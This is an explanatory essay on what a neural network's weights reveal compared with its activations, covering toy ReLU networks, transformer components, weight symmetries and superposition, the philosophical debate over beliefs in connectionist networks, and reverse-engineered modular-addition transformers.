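# What a neural network's weights reveal about how it processes an input

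## Reading weights and running the network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments until the outputs on example data are good enough. The weights then stay fixed, so the finished network applies the same ones to every input. The number of weights can range from half a dozen in a textbook example to hundreds of billions in a large language model.

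Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes on its way to an output, and they change with the input. In a typical layer, each unit (or neuron) multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. One common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The next layer takes these results as its input, and so on until the last layer produces the output. One execution from start to finish is called a forward pass, or a run. The number of units, the connections between them and the nonlinear function make up the architecture, which the designers choose before training.

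Given the architecture, the weights "fully specify" what a network does, as Atkinson (2024) puts it in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*. This holds for any input distribution, meaning the inputs a network meets and how often it meets each. In principle, then, the weights contain everything needed to explain how the network processes an input. Extracting that explanation by static inspection, which means analysing the weights and architecture without running the network on inputs, is a separate problem. Researchers have tried it relatively rarely, which surprised Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021, *Visualizing Weights*) because neuroscientists would greatly value the equivalent information about a brain.

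### Two hidden units

A very small network shows what is at stake. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − 3), y = h1 + 10·h2

The largest weight by far is the 10. On the input (1, 1), x1 − 3 is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the 10 is multiplied by 0 and contributes nothing to the output. On (4, 1), it contributes two thirds of the output.

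| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Output y | Output without the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (4, 1) | 5 | 1 | 15 | 5 |
| (4, −5) | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

A reader can work out more than this table shows without running the network. Unit h2 is zero unless x1 exceeds 3, and h1 is zero unless x1 + x2 is positive, which leaves four cases. With both units on, y = 11·x1 + x2 − 30. With only h1 on, y = x1 + x2; with only h2 on, y = 10·x1 − 30; with neither, y = 0. These formulas cover every possible pair of inputs, while testing alone covers only the pairs tried. For example, a thousand test inputs with x1 below 3 would all fit the simpler rule y = ReLU(x1 + x2), and none would show that, with h1 on, the output rises eleven times as fast with x1 once x1 exceeds 3.

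Each additional ReLU unit can double the number of on-off patterns, so a thousand units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Many of those patterns may be impossible, but the rest are still too many to list by hand.

The weights show that h2 acts only when x1 exceeds 3, but not how often that happens. With the same weights, h2 will seldom matter if x1 is the number of children in a household, but it will matter practically every day if x1 is the midday temperature in Cairo in degrees Celsius.

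One might want to know at least three things about this network. The first is what it would do on any input, which the weights specify. The second is what it does on a particular input, which requires running it or doing the same arithmetic by hand. The third is what information it uses to get from that input to its output, which requires comparing the actual run with one in which something is different. For example, the weight on x2 is the same in every run, but whether changing x2 affects the output depends on the input. On (4, 1), raising x2 by one raises the output by one. On (4, −5), lowering x2 to −600 leaves the output at 10, because h1 is off either way.

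### Stored, decodable and used content

The same example helps separate three senses in which a network can "contain" information. One is stored content, which is information that the weights hold. The threshold at 3 is stored even during a run on (1, 1), where it doesn't affect the result. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar distinction for states such as belief. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. In a neural network, the counterpart of such a dormant belief would be in the weights, and the counterpart of an active judgement would be in the activations.

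Decodable content is information that an observer can read from the activations on a given input. On (4, 1), the observer sees h1 = 5 and h2 = 1 and can work out both inputs, since h2 gives x1 = 4 and h1 then gives x2 = 1. On (1, 1), the observer sees h1 = 2 and h2 = 0 and learns only that the inputs add up to 2 and that x1 is at most 3.

Used content is information whose change would alter the output on that input. Information can be decodable without being used. Suppose the network had a third input x3 and a third unit h3 = ReLU(x3), with an outgoing weight of 0. A positive x3 could be read from h3, but the output would never depend on it. Here the zero weight shows that x3 is unused, but large networks rarely contain such clear evidence.

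Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found that language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another can encode linguistic properties that the task does not require. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, still list assuming that a network uses the information it represents among the errors in arguments about networks. They point to a parallel in human vision, where experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

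Whether information counts as "decodable" also depends on how powerful a decoder one allows. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish between information being present and being in a usable format. In their example, the retina's output carries the information needed to identify an object, but a simple linear readout cannot extract the object's identity until the brain has processed the signal further. A sufficiently elaborate decoder could do that processing itself, and we would then learn little from its success about the system under study.

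### Methods that work on activations

Discussions of "looking inside" a network often lump weight reading together with techniques that require running the network. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) reviews the method and its shortcomings. Another is activation tracing, which follows the active units or features of one run from layer to layer and estimates how much each contributes to the next. Tracing uses the weights, but it explains the model's behaviour on a specific example. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) contrasts this with reasoning about the model more broadly.

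Activation patching replaces some activations in one run with those from another, to test what they cause. It is the most direct of the three tests of use, but as Hu and colleagues point out, its results can vary with how the experimenter corrupts the input and scores the outcome. Ablation, the removal or zeroing of a part, can also mislead, because later parts of a model can partly make up for the loss of an attention head, by different amounts on different inputs. A small change in the output is therefore weak evidence that the model was not using the ablated part.

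Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, describes working from weights alone as closer to reading a program than to observing a computation. The practical argument for doing so is that probes can miss behaviours. Probes depend on a particular set of data, as Atkinson notes, and a behaviour that appears only under a rare combination of conditions may never occur in that data. Atkinson still thinks it would be foolish to discard activations, because they provide so much information, and sees reading weights as a complement to them.

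### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers, and several later cases depend on how their parts fit together. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix (W_E) turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself.

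Attention heads move information between positions. Each head has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, and together these give a score for every pair of positions i and j:

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

Here x_i and x_j are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and the head collects information from the other positions in those proportions. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what it collects and what it adds to the stream. The matrix products W_Qᵀ W_K and W_O W_V are fixed, so they can be inspected without running the network, but the shares can't be because they depend on the vectors x.

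*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) presents a measure, calculated from the weights, for models that encode position by rotating the queries and keys. It compares the part of a head's scoring matrix that changes with the distance between two tokens to the part that does not. If the measure is zero, distance does not affect the head's scores on any text, over the range of distances in the calculation. If it is high, distance could affect the scores but might not on a given text, a distinction Bento calls "capacity, not usage".

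MLP layers work on each position separately. They map the stream vector to a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, apply a nonlinear function and project the result back down. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix (W_U) converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token. A transformer with no layers would consist of the product W_U W_E, a fixed table of which token tends to follow which, with "Obama" scoring high after "Barack". In a model with layers, this direct path is one of many contributions to the logits. Because the stream is a sum, multiplying the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of a later one gives the direct link between them, called a virtual weight.

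### Why a single weight means little by itself

The outgoing weight of 10 in the two-unit network is partly the result of an arbitrary choice of scale. If we multiply the incoming weight and bias of h2 by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the unit becomes ReLU(10·x1 − 30) and the output becomes y = h1 + h2. Every input gives the same result as before, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same amount. The outgoing weight is now 1, but the product of the incoming and outgoing weights is still 10, so a reader should look at the product.

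The order of the units in a layer is also arbitrary. A layer of d units has d! orderings that all compute the same function, provided each unit keeps its connections; for 100 units, that number has 158 digits. Reordering works with any nonlinear function, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains, but rescaling requires one that behaves like the ReLU, so it fails for the S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh. With tanh, one can instead flip the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit without changing the function, according to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025).

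Attention heads allow many more changes to the weights that leave the output the same. In the basic design, one can apply any invertible matrix to the keys and undo it in the queries without changing the scores. Rotary position encoding permits fewer of these changes, but *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that one can still rescale a head's queries and rescale its keys by the inverse factor. Even the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, since one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. An individual entry of W_Q therefore means nothing on its own, but the product W_Qᵀ W_K does not depend on the choice of the head's internal coordinates.

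Atkinson retrained roughly the last third of a small image classifier 60,000 times, each time to recognise one category chosen at random from 1,000, and then trained a transformer to identify the category from the retrained weights. The transformer's top ten guesses included the right category 47% of the time. When Atkinson added up to 400 copies of each classifier with the units reordered, the figure rose to 86.2%. The copies behaved the same as the originals, so the gain presumably came from the transformer learning to ignore the order of the units.

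Superposition is probably a worse obstacle to reading weights than symmetries, which let different weights do the same thing. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that stands for one interpretable property. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the same weight takes part in representing several features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were often active, the networks kept only the two most important. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, the networks represented more of them, with some overlap.

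Sparsity matters because the scheme works only if certain pairs of features are seldom active together. Five directions spread evenly around a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and at −0.81 on the other two. A ReLU with a small negative bias removes both errors. But if two features that share a neighbour are active together, the inactive feature between them registers at 0.62, while the two active ones drop to 0.19.

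Features in a large transformer are under considerable pressure to share the dimensions of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. A weight attached to one of those dimensions is therefore likely to carry a little of many features. Even a perfect list of features would not fully solve this problem, because the virtual weight between two features can be large when they never interact on real text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measures this interference directly.

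### Weights as a compiled program

Voss and colleagues compare understanding a network to reverse engineering a compiled program. The weights correspond to the machine instructions that a compiler produces from human-readable source code. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) extends the comparison by treating the architecture as the machine that runs the program, the activations as its memory, and a neuron or feature as a variable.

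The comparison holds in some respects. Unit h2 of the small network is an if-statement (if x1 exceeds 3, add ten times the excess), and a program file, like the weights, doesn't show how often its users trigger a given branch. Olah stresses that code is a finite description of behaviour over an enormous space of inputs, which is why engineers can understand a program without trying every input. An instruction such as y = x + 5 is meaningless until one knows what x and y stand for, and so is a weight between two hidden units until one knows what the units represent. The first layer of an image model is easier to read because its weights apply directly to the red, green and blue values of pixels. For deeper layers, Voss and colleagues had to label each unit with an automatically generated picture of what activates it most before the weights between units made sense.

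The analogy between a network's weights and a compiled program breaks down because the two have different origins. A compiled program began as source code that someone wrote with names and purposes in mind, so a reverse engineer of software can count on a readable original having existed. Training goes straight from an objective to parameters, with nothing like source code in between, as the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* points out. Whether a readable version of a network exists at all is an open question. The analogy is also weak for memory, because most bytes in a computer's memory hold one thing, whereas many neurons respond to several unrelated features. Olah regards this as a really tricky problem for the whole approach.

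A weight's size is also a poor guide to its importance. Voss and colleagues mostly studied the largest weights, and they say they do not know how much the many small ones they left unexamined matter.

Multiplying the weights of successive layers together can also mislead, because it leaves out the nonlinear steps between them. Voss and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with units that detect boundaries between finely and coarsely textured regions, whichever side the fine texture is on. Each such unit combines detectors for the two opposite arrangements. When they multiplied the weights, the two contributions cancelled, and fine texture appeared to have no influence on the unit, although its influence is strong. In the simplest case, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x, but without the ReLUs it becomes x − x, which is zero. One remedy they suggest is to compute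 one unit's influence on another for a particular image, which requires running the network.

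## Sixteen propositions in one small network

It is easier to say that a network has learned that dogs have fur than to say whether any part of its weights corresponds to that sentence. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that in one kind of network no part does. Connectionism is the attempt to explain the mind with artificial neural networks, and folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if networks of this kind are the right model of human memory, then beliefs as we ordinarily conceive of them do not exist, but they left open whether the networks are the right model.

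### The network and its training

Their example has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Its 73 weights and biases include one bias for each hidden unit and one for the output unit. Each input is a string of 16 ones and zeros that represents a sentence. The first eight digits encode the animal (11000011 for dogs, 11001100 for cats, 11110000 for fish) and the last eight encode the attribute. Ramsey and colleagues adjusted the weights by backpropagation, the standard training method, until the output was above 0.9 for each of ten true sentences and below 0.1 for each of six false ones. They called the result Network A, then trained Network B the same way on those sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs".

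| Attribute | Inputs 9–16 | Number on | Dogs | Cats | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 00001111 | 4 | true | true | – |
| paws | 00110011 | 4 | true | true | – |
| legs | 00111100 | 4 | true | (true) | false |
| fleas | 00111111 | 6 | true | true | false |
| scales | 00110000 | 2 | false | (false) | true |
| fins | 00001100 | 2 | false | false | true |
| gills | 00000011 | 2 | – | false | true |
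| eggs | 11001000 | 3 | – | – | true (Network B only) |

The two entries in brackets were not in the training set, but Network A gave the right output for both. A dash marks a combination for which the paper reports nothing.

### The argument in steps

1. Common sense treats beliefs as separate states, each with its own meaning, which can cause actions and other beliefs. One belief can be at work while another stays idle.
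2. In Network A, no separate part stands for any one proposition. Each weight and bias helps to encode many propositions, and many weights take part in every output.
3. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether a particular stored proposition helped to cause a particular output.
4. So nothing in such a network could be a belief in the common-sense meaning of the word.

Ramsey and colleagues call the view in step 1 propositional modularity. They support it with the way we talk about forgetting. Henry, for example, may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying, and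 we ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which belief he used, or whether he used both.

Older models of memory fit this picture. In a semantic network, a diagram of labelled nodes and links, each proposition has its own node. A modeller can delete one node without changing the rest, and a search can end without reaching the node for "Cats have paws". Network A has no nodes for individual propositions. When its input is "Dogs have fur", the four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 (apparently percentages), and all four feed into the output.

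Ramsey and colleagues also consider what different networks have in common. We ordinarily group together everyone who believes that dogs have fur and make generalisations about them. Networks A and B both store that information, as would countless others trained on a few more or fewer sentences, but Ramsey and colleagues find no shared feature that a connectionist could describe. They conclude that, to a connectionist, these networks are a "chaotically disjunctive set" and not a natural kind.

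They limit these claims to networks that spread their information widely, have hidden units with no obvious interpretation, and are meant as psychological theories. The argument does not cover a network meant only to show how a brain might implement some other theory of memory.

### What the input codes reveal

Ramsey and colleagues print the trained weights but do not use them to establish step 2. The input codes alone show that the step needs some qualification. Inputs 9 and 10 are off in all sixteen sentences, so the eight weights leading from them are always multiplied by zero. Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from, so training on these sentences leaves all eight at their starting values, and they hold no information about dogs, cats or fish. Two sentences can also use mostly different input weights. "Dogs have fur" turns on eight inputs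 and "Fish have scales" turns on six, but they share only inputs 1 and 2, which are on for every sentence. They do share all the biases and the four weights into the output.

The codes also follow a simple pattern that the paper doesn't mention. For dogs and cats, a sentence is true if at least four of the attribute inputs are on; for fish, it is true if fewer than four are on. All seventeen training sentences obey this rule, and so do Network A's two correct outputs on new sentences. Let k be the number of attribute inputs that are on, and let f be 1 for fish and 0 otherwise. Two hidden units are then enough:

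h1 is on when k − 10f > 3.5; h2 is on when 10f − k > 6.5

h1 turns on when a dog or cat is paired with an attribute that fits it, and h2 does the same for fish. The output should be high when either unit is on. These weights are easy to read, but no part of the network stands for "Dogs have fur" as opposed to "Dogs have paws". A network can therefore be fully intelligible without containing separate propositions, because it can store a rule instead. We can't tell from the outputs whether Network A learned this rule, because many other functions fit the same sentences.

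Ramsey and colleagues describe the differences between Networks A and B as many and widespread. Stich had made the same point two years earlier in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, where he noted that weights shift throughout a network when a modeller retrains it to change one answer. But adding "Fish have eggs" to Network A does not require such widespread changes. Input 9 is on for that sentence and off for the other sixteen, so one could change only the four weights leading from input 9, choosing them so that each hidden unit receives the same total input as it does for "Fish have fins". The output for "Fish have eggs" would then be the same as for "Fish have fins", above 0.9, and the other sixteen outputs would not change. The output for "Dogs have eggs" probably would, so this would not add precisely one proposition. Some of the differences between A and B may also be superficial,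 since the four hidden units can be arranged in any of 24 orders.

### Replies to the argument

Ramsey and colleagues considered whether their network might store each proposition separately in a way nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, but someone who understood the system could still erase only that sentence. They concede that finding such a code in their network would seriously undermine the argument, and they leave it to the critic to show that one is likely. Step 2 is therefore an empirical claim, and later attempts to split a trained network's weights into parts that each do one job are directly relevant to it.

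Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attack the move from step 2 to step 3. As they read it, the argument assumes that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. Their counterexample is a network that Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. The argument's proponents can answer that no feature of this network is really both discrete and distributed. The same answer would apply to the four-weight edit, which works because "eggs" has its own input, while the weights for "fish" and the weights into the output still serve other sentences.

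Egan's own objection is that step 3 doesn't follow, because a representation can be spread over many weights and still cause things. Ramsey and colleagues would have to argue that distributed representations have no effects, but they do not argue this. Egan adds that what one science describes as a single cause need not count as a single thing in a more basic science. Geneticists can say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia even if the gene's structure has no special importance in biochemistry. The example is not ideal, since biochemists traced the disease to one changed amino acid in haemoglobin in the 1950s, but the general point does not depend on it. That point leaves Ramsey and colleagues with a narrower and better question. Even if every stored proposition can have effects, what would make it true that the hotel belief had an effect on one occasion and the train belief on another?

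The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a test for this: a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. By this test, my belief that there has been a car crash caused me to call for help, but my belief that cats have fur did not. Stich replies in *Do True Believers Exist?* with the case of Clouseau. Suppose that the train belief led to Clouseau's inference. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly imply that the train belief was not a cause. Ablation has the same weakness when another part of a model makes up for the part removed. In Network A, it is also hard to say what the network would be like without a given proposition. Leaving a sentence out of the training set may not remove the proposition, because the network gave the right output for "Cats have legs" without training on it.

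Beliefs might instead be patterns of activation in the hidden units, since each sentence produces its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that a belief, such as that kangaroos are marsupials, lasts for years, whereas a pattern of activation disappears once the network has processed the input. Critics then suggest that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues agree that dispositions last, but object that nobody can tell whether the disposition to respond to one sentence played a part in the response to another. Egan, much like Chalmers, explains lasting beliefs by connection strengths and learning history, and active beliefs by current activations, and sees no need for a single account of both kinds. This account gives no method for matching a particular belief to connection strengths and learning history or to activations.

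Other critics reject step 1. In *Classical and Connectionist Models*, Corbí (1993) denies that common-sense beliefs are basically discrete, and argues that each depends to a moderate degree on the others. Egan accepts that common sense treats beliefs as inner causes, but finds no evidence that it assumes anything about how the brain realises them. Children can attribute beliefs by the age of six or seven, and nothing suggests that they have views on the structure of memory. Ramsey and colleagues can reply that step 1 concerns what beliefs do, not what they are made of, so the Clouseau question remains. But by 1994 Stich, one of those colleagues, had come to doubt how both sides were arguing. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Stich (1994) wrote that philosophers cannot discover by reflection alone what ordinary people assume about beliefs, and included himself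 among those who had tried.

Readers who accept every earlier step can still object to step 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* reports the complaint that networks of this type, in which signals travel only forward, are too weak to explain short-term memory. This does not affect the conditional claim, which does not depend on whether such networks are adequate. A more serious problem is that a theory can be wrong about something that exists, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich accepts that false common-sense claims about beliefs would not by themselves show that there are no beliefs, and suspects that the question of whether beliefs exist has no definite answer. The claim about the network still holds if he is right, because it does not depend on what we decide to call a belief.

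### Tacit knowledge

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed an account of tacit knowledge on which a network can know a rule that isn't written anywhere inside it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) places tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program knows a rule explicitly if it looks up a stored statement of the rule. A system conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, which is a weak condition because the same behaviour can fit several rules. For example, an image classifier that separates cats from dogs may conform both to a rule about pointed ears and to a rule about slitted pupils. A system knows a rule tacitly only if one internal cause underlies all the behaviour that the rule covers.

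The two-unit version of the animal network meets this condition. Unit h1 produces the high output for all seven true training sentences about dogs and cats, so switching it off makes all seven outputs wrong and doesn't affect the outputs for the fish sentences. Another network could give the same outputs with a separate hidden unit for each true sentence. Switching off one of those units would make only one output wrong, so on Davies's account that network would not know the rule.

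Davies set three conditions. The inputs and outputs must have meanings, a common cause must connect them in the way the rule describes, and the inputs that the rule covers must share some property that engages this cause. Davies thought that distributed networks fail the last condition. In a standard example from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, a network uses similar patterns to represent coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar, but no identical "coffee" pattern occurs in all three.

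Budding argues that this demand is too strict for language models. It should be enough that inputs with similar meanings land close together in the model's vector space, provided that the model then processes them through the same mechanism. Interventions can provide evidence of this. If a model tacitly knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, changing the common cause should change its answers to every question that depends on the tower's location, however one phrases it, but not its answers about the location of the Brandenburg Gate. If the model has memorised each sentence separately, the change should affect only one of them.

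Budding finds preliminary support in experiments on GPT-J, an early language model, in which researchers tried to locate and edit single facts. Their edits mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. But Budding notes that later researchers could edit facts about as well at other places in the model, so the location of any common cause is uncertain. Any such cause may also extend over several layers.

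Two further doubts seem reasonable. Budding has the embedding layer group similar inputs, but a token's initial embedding contains nothing about the words around it, so the model must recognise paraphrases largely in later layers. And a successful edit shows that a change at one place can control many answers, but not that the unedited model produced those answers through that place. A stronger test would also disable the supposed common cause and check that the related answers fail together while the others are unaffected.

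### Weights or activations

Davies's account concerns lasting structure, and therefore mainly the weights. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein focus instead on a language model's activations, which they hypothesize refer to things in the world and can be true or false. They distinguish these temporary states from the "more permanent weights", which they say encode the model's learned knowledge.

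They draw five conditions from philosophical theories of representation. An inner state should carry information about the world, help to cause behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and result from a process of selection. They rely on probes for the first condition and interventions for the second. In one example, a model reads "I ate these" and should favour "apples" over "apple" as the next word. If an experimenter changes the supposed representation of "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely, the model was probably using that representation. As evidence of matching structure, they cite work in which models trained only on text arranged colour words in a way that partly matched human judgements of how similar the colours look.

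These conditions make a good case for activations, but they do not exclude weights. Training selects weights directly and activations only through them. Weights also help to cause every output, and they can carry information about the world, because a network trained on different facts would generally end up with different weights. But the weights are the same for every input, so only the activations in Network A can indicate that the current sentence is about fish. The activations for "Dogs have fur", in turn, need not reveal how the network would respond to "Fish have gills", although the weights already determine that response.

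Goldstein and Levinstein are thus looking for states that represent the present input and change with it, while Ramsey and colleagues are looking for beliefs, such as one about kangaroos, that last while a person thinks about something else. Weights can provide this persistence, but in a network like Network A the same weights do so for many propositions at once. A reader who wants to know what a particular weight contributes to a particular answer therefore still has to work through the computation for that input.

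## A network that learned modular addition

The outputs of Ramsey and colleagues' Network A do not show which rule it learned. Researchers have made more progress with small transformers trained on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, where the modulus is 12, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1.

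Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. Its input is three tokens (a, b and an equals sign), and the logits at the equals sign give the answer. The model has a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

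### Addition as rotation

The network represents each number as an angle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding matrix turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for b. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two points into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

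sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The output weights multiply these by cos(wc) and sin(wc) for each candidate answer c and add the results:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. The logit for c is a weighted sum of such terms, one for each of a few frequencies.

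With a modulus of 7, one can follow the arithmetic by hand. At k = 1, the number 3 becomes the point (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97). The first two formulas combine them into (0.62, 0.78), which is the point for 1, the remainder of 8 on division by 7. The third formula, cos(2π(8 − c)/7), then gives each candidate a score:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
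| Score at k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score at k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores highest, but it leads candidates 0 and 2 by only 0.38. A second frequency raises the lead to 1.60. Using several frequencies matters more modulo 113. At k = 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, but at k = 35 it scores −0.990.

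### Which evidence came from the weights

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had an appreciable size in the embedding matrix. They multiplied the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding matrix to get the direct map from neurons to logits. Waves at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) account for nearly all of this map. The sixth frequency in the embedding seems to play no significant part later in the network.

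One can also work out part of the attention mechanism without running the network. The query always comes from the equals sign, so each head gives each number a fixed score that one can calculate from the weights. Across the numbers, each head's scores were close to a single wave.

Nanda and colleagues could not tell from the matrices alone what the MLP neurons compute between the embedding and the output, so they ran the network on the possible pairs and fitted formulas to its activations. They then replaced or removed parts to see how the loss changed. The loss is lower when the network gives more probability to the right answers, and guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73.

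| Check | What it used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the neuron-to-logit map from waves at five frequencies | Weights | The error is under 0.55% of the map's size |
| Fit one wave to each head's table of scores | Weights | Explains 92–99% of the variance |
| Compare activations with cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) | Activations | Explains 93–98% of the variance |
| Fit each neuron with a formula in one frequency | Activations | Explains over 85% of the variance for 433 of 512 neurons |
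| Fit the logits with five cosine terms | Outputs | Explains 95% of the variance |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | Ablation | Loss rises from 2.41 to 2.48 (× 10⁻⁷) |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output map reads | Ablation | Loss falls to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | Ablation | Loss rises to 5.27 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the network uses the ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing them makes the network perform worse than guessing, while removing all its other activity improves its performance. That other activity is presumably left over from memorisation.

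Even the first row depends on running the network. Multiplying the two output matrices ignores the path by which the residual stream bypasses the MLP layer. Nanda and colleagues justified this by running the network with that path set to zero. Accuracy did not change, and the loss stayed below one millionth.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, passed the same tests but used three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones. The frequencies therefore have to be found again for each network, but the same method works. The analysis can also reveal learning before it shows in the test results. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the first network's loss on unseen pairs stayed high, but the loss calculated from its key frequencies alone had already begun to fall.

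### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the rotation method the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They found that circles in the embedding matrix are not enough to identify it. They trained networks to add modulo 59, including a standard transformer and one whose attention they fixed so that it did not depend on the input. Both learned circular embeddings and solved the task.

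The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b. Standard attention can do this approximately, because one input can affect how much of the other a head collects. A network with fixed attention can only add the two points before they reach the MLP layer. What Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm works from the midpoint between them, which lies inside the circle, at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre. The midpoint points either in the direction of half the summed angle or in exactly the opposite direction. Absolute values, which a pair of ReLU units can compute, remove that ambiguity. The two algorithms give different logits:

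Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. At k = 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 each time, but the Pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. The Pizza's score for 2 + 6 is low because 2 and 6 are nearly opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre. Networks compensate for this by using several circles at once.

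Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart with two tests that require running the network. In the first, they reduced the fixed-attention network's embeddings to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. The second test measured how much the logit for the right answer depends on a − b, on a scale from 0 (it depends only on a − b) to 1 (it does not depend on a − b). The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85.

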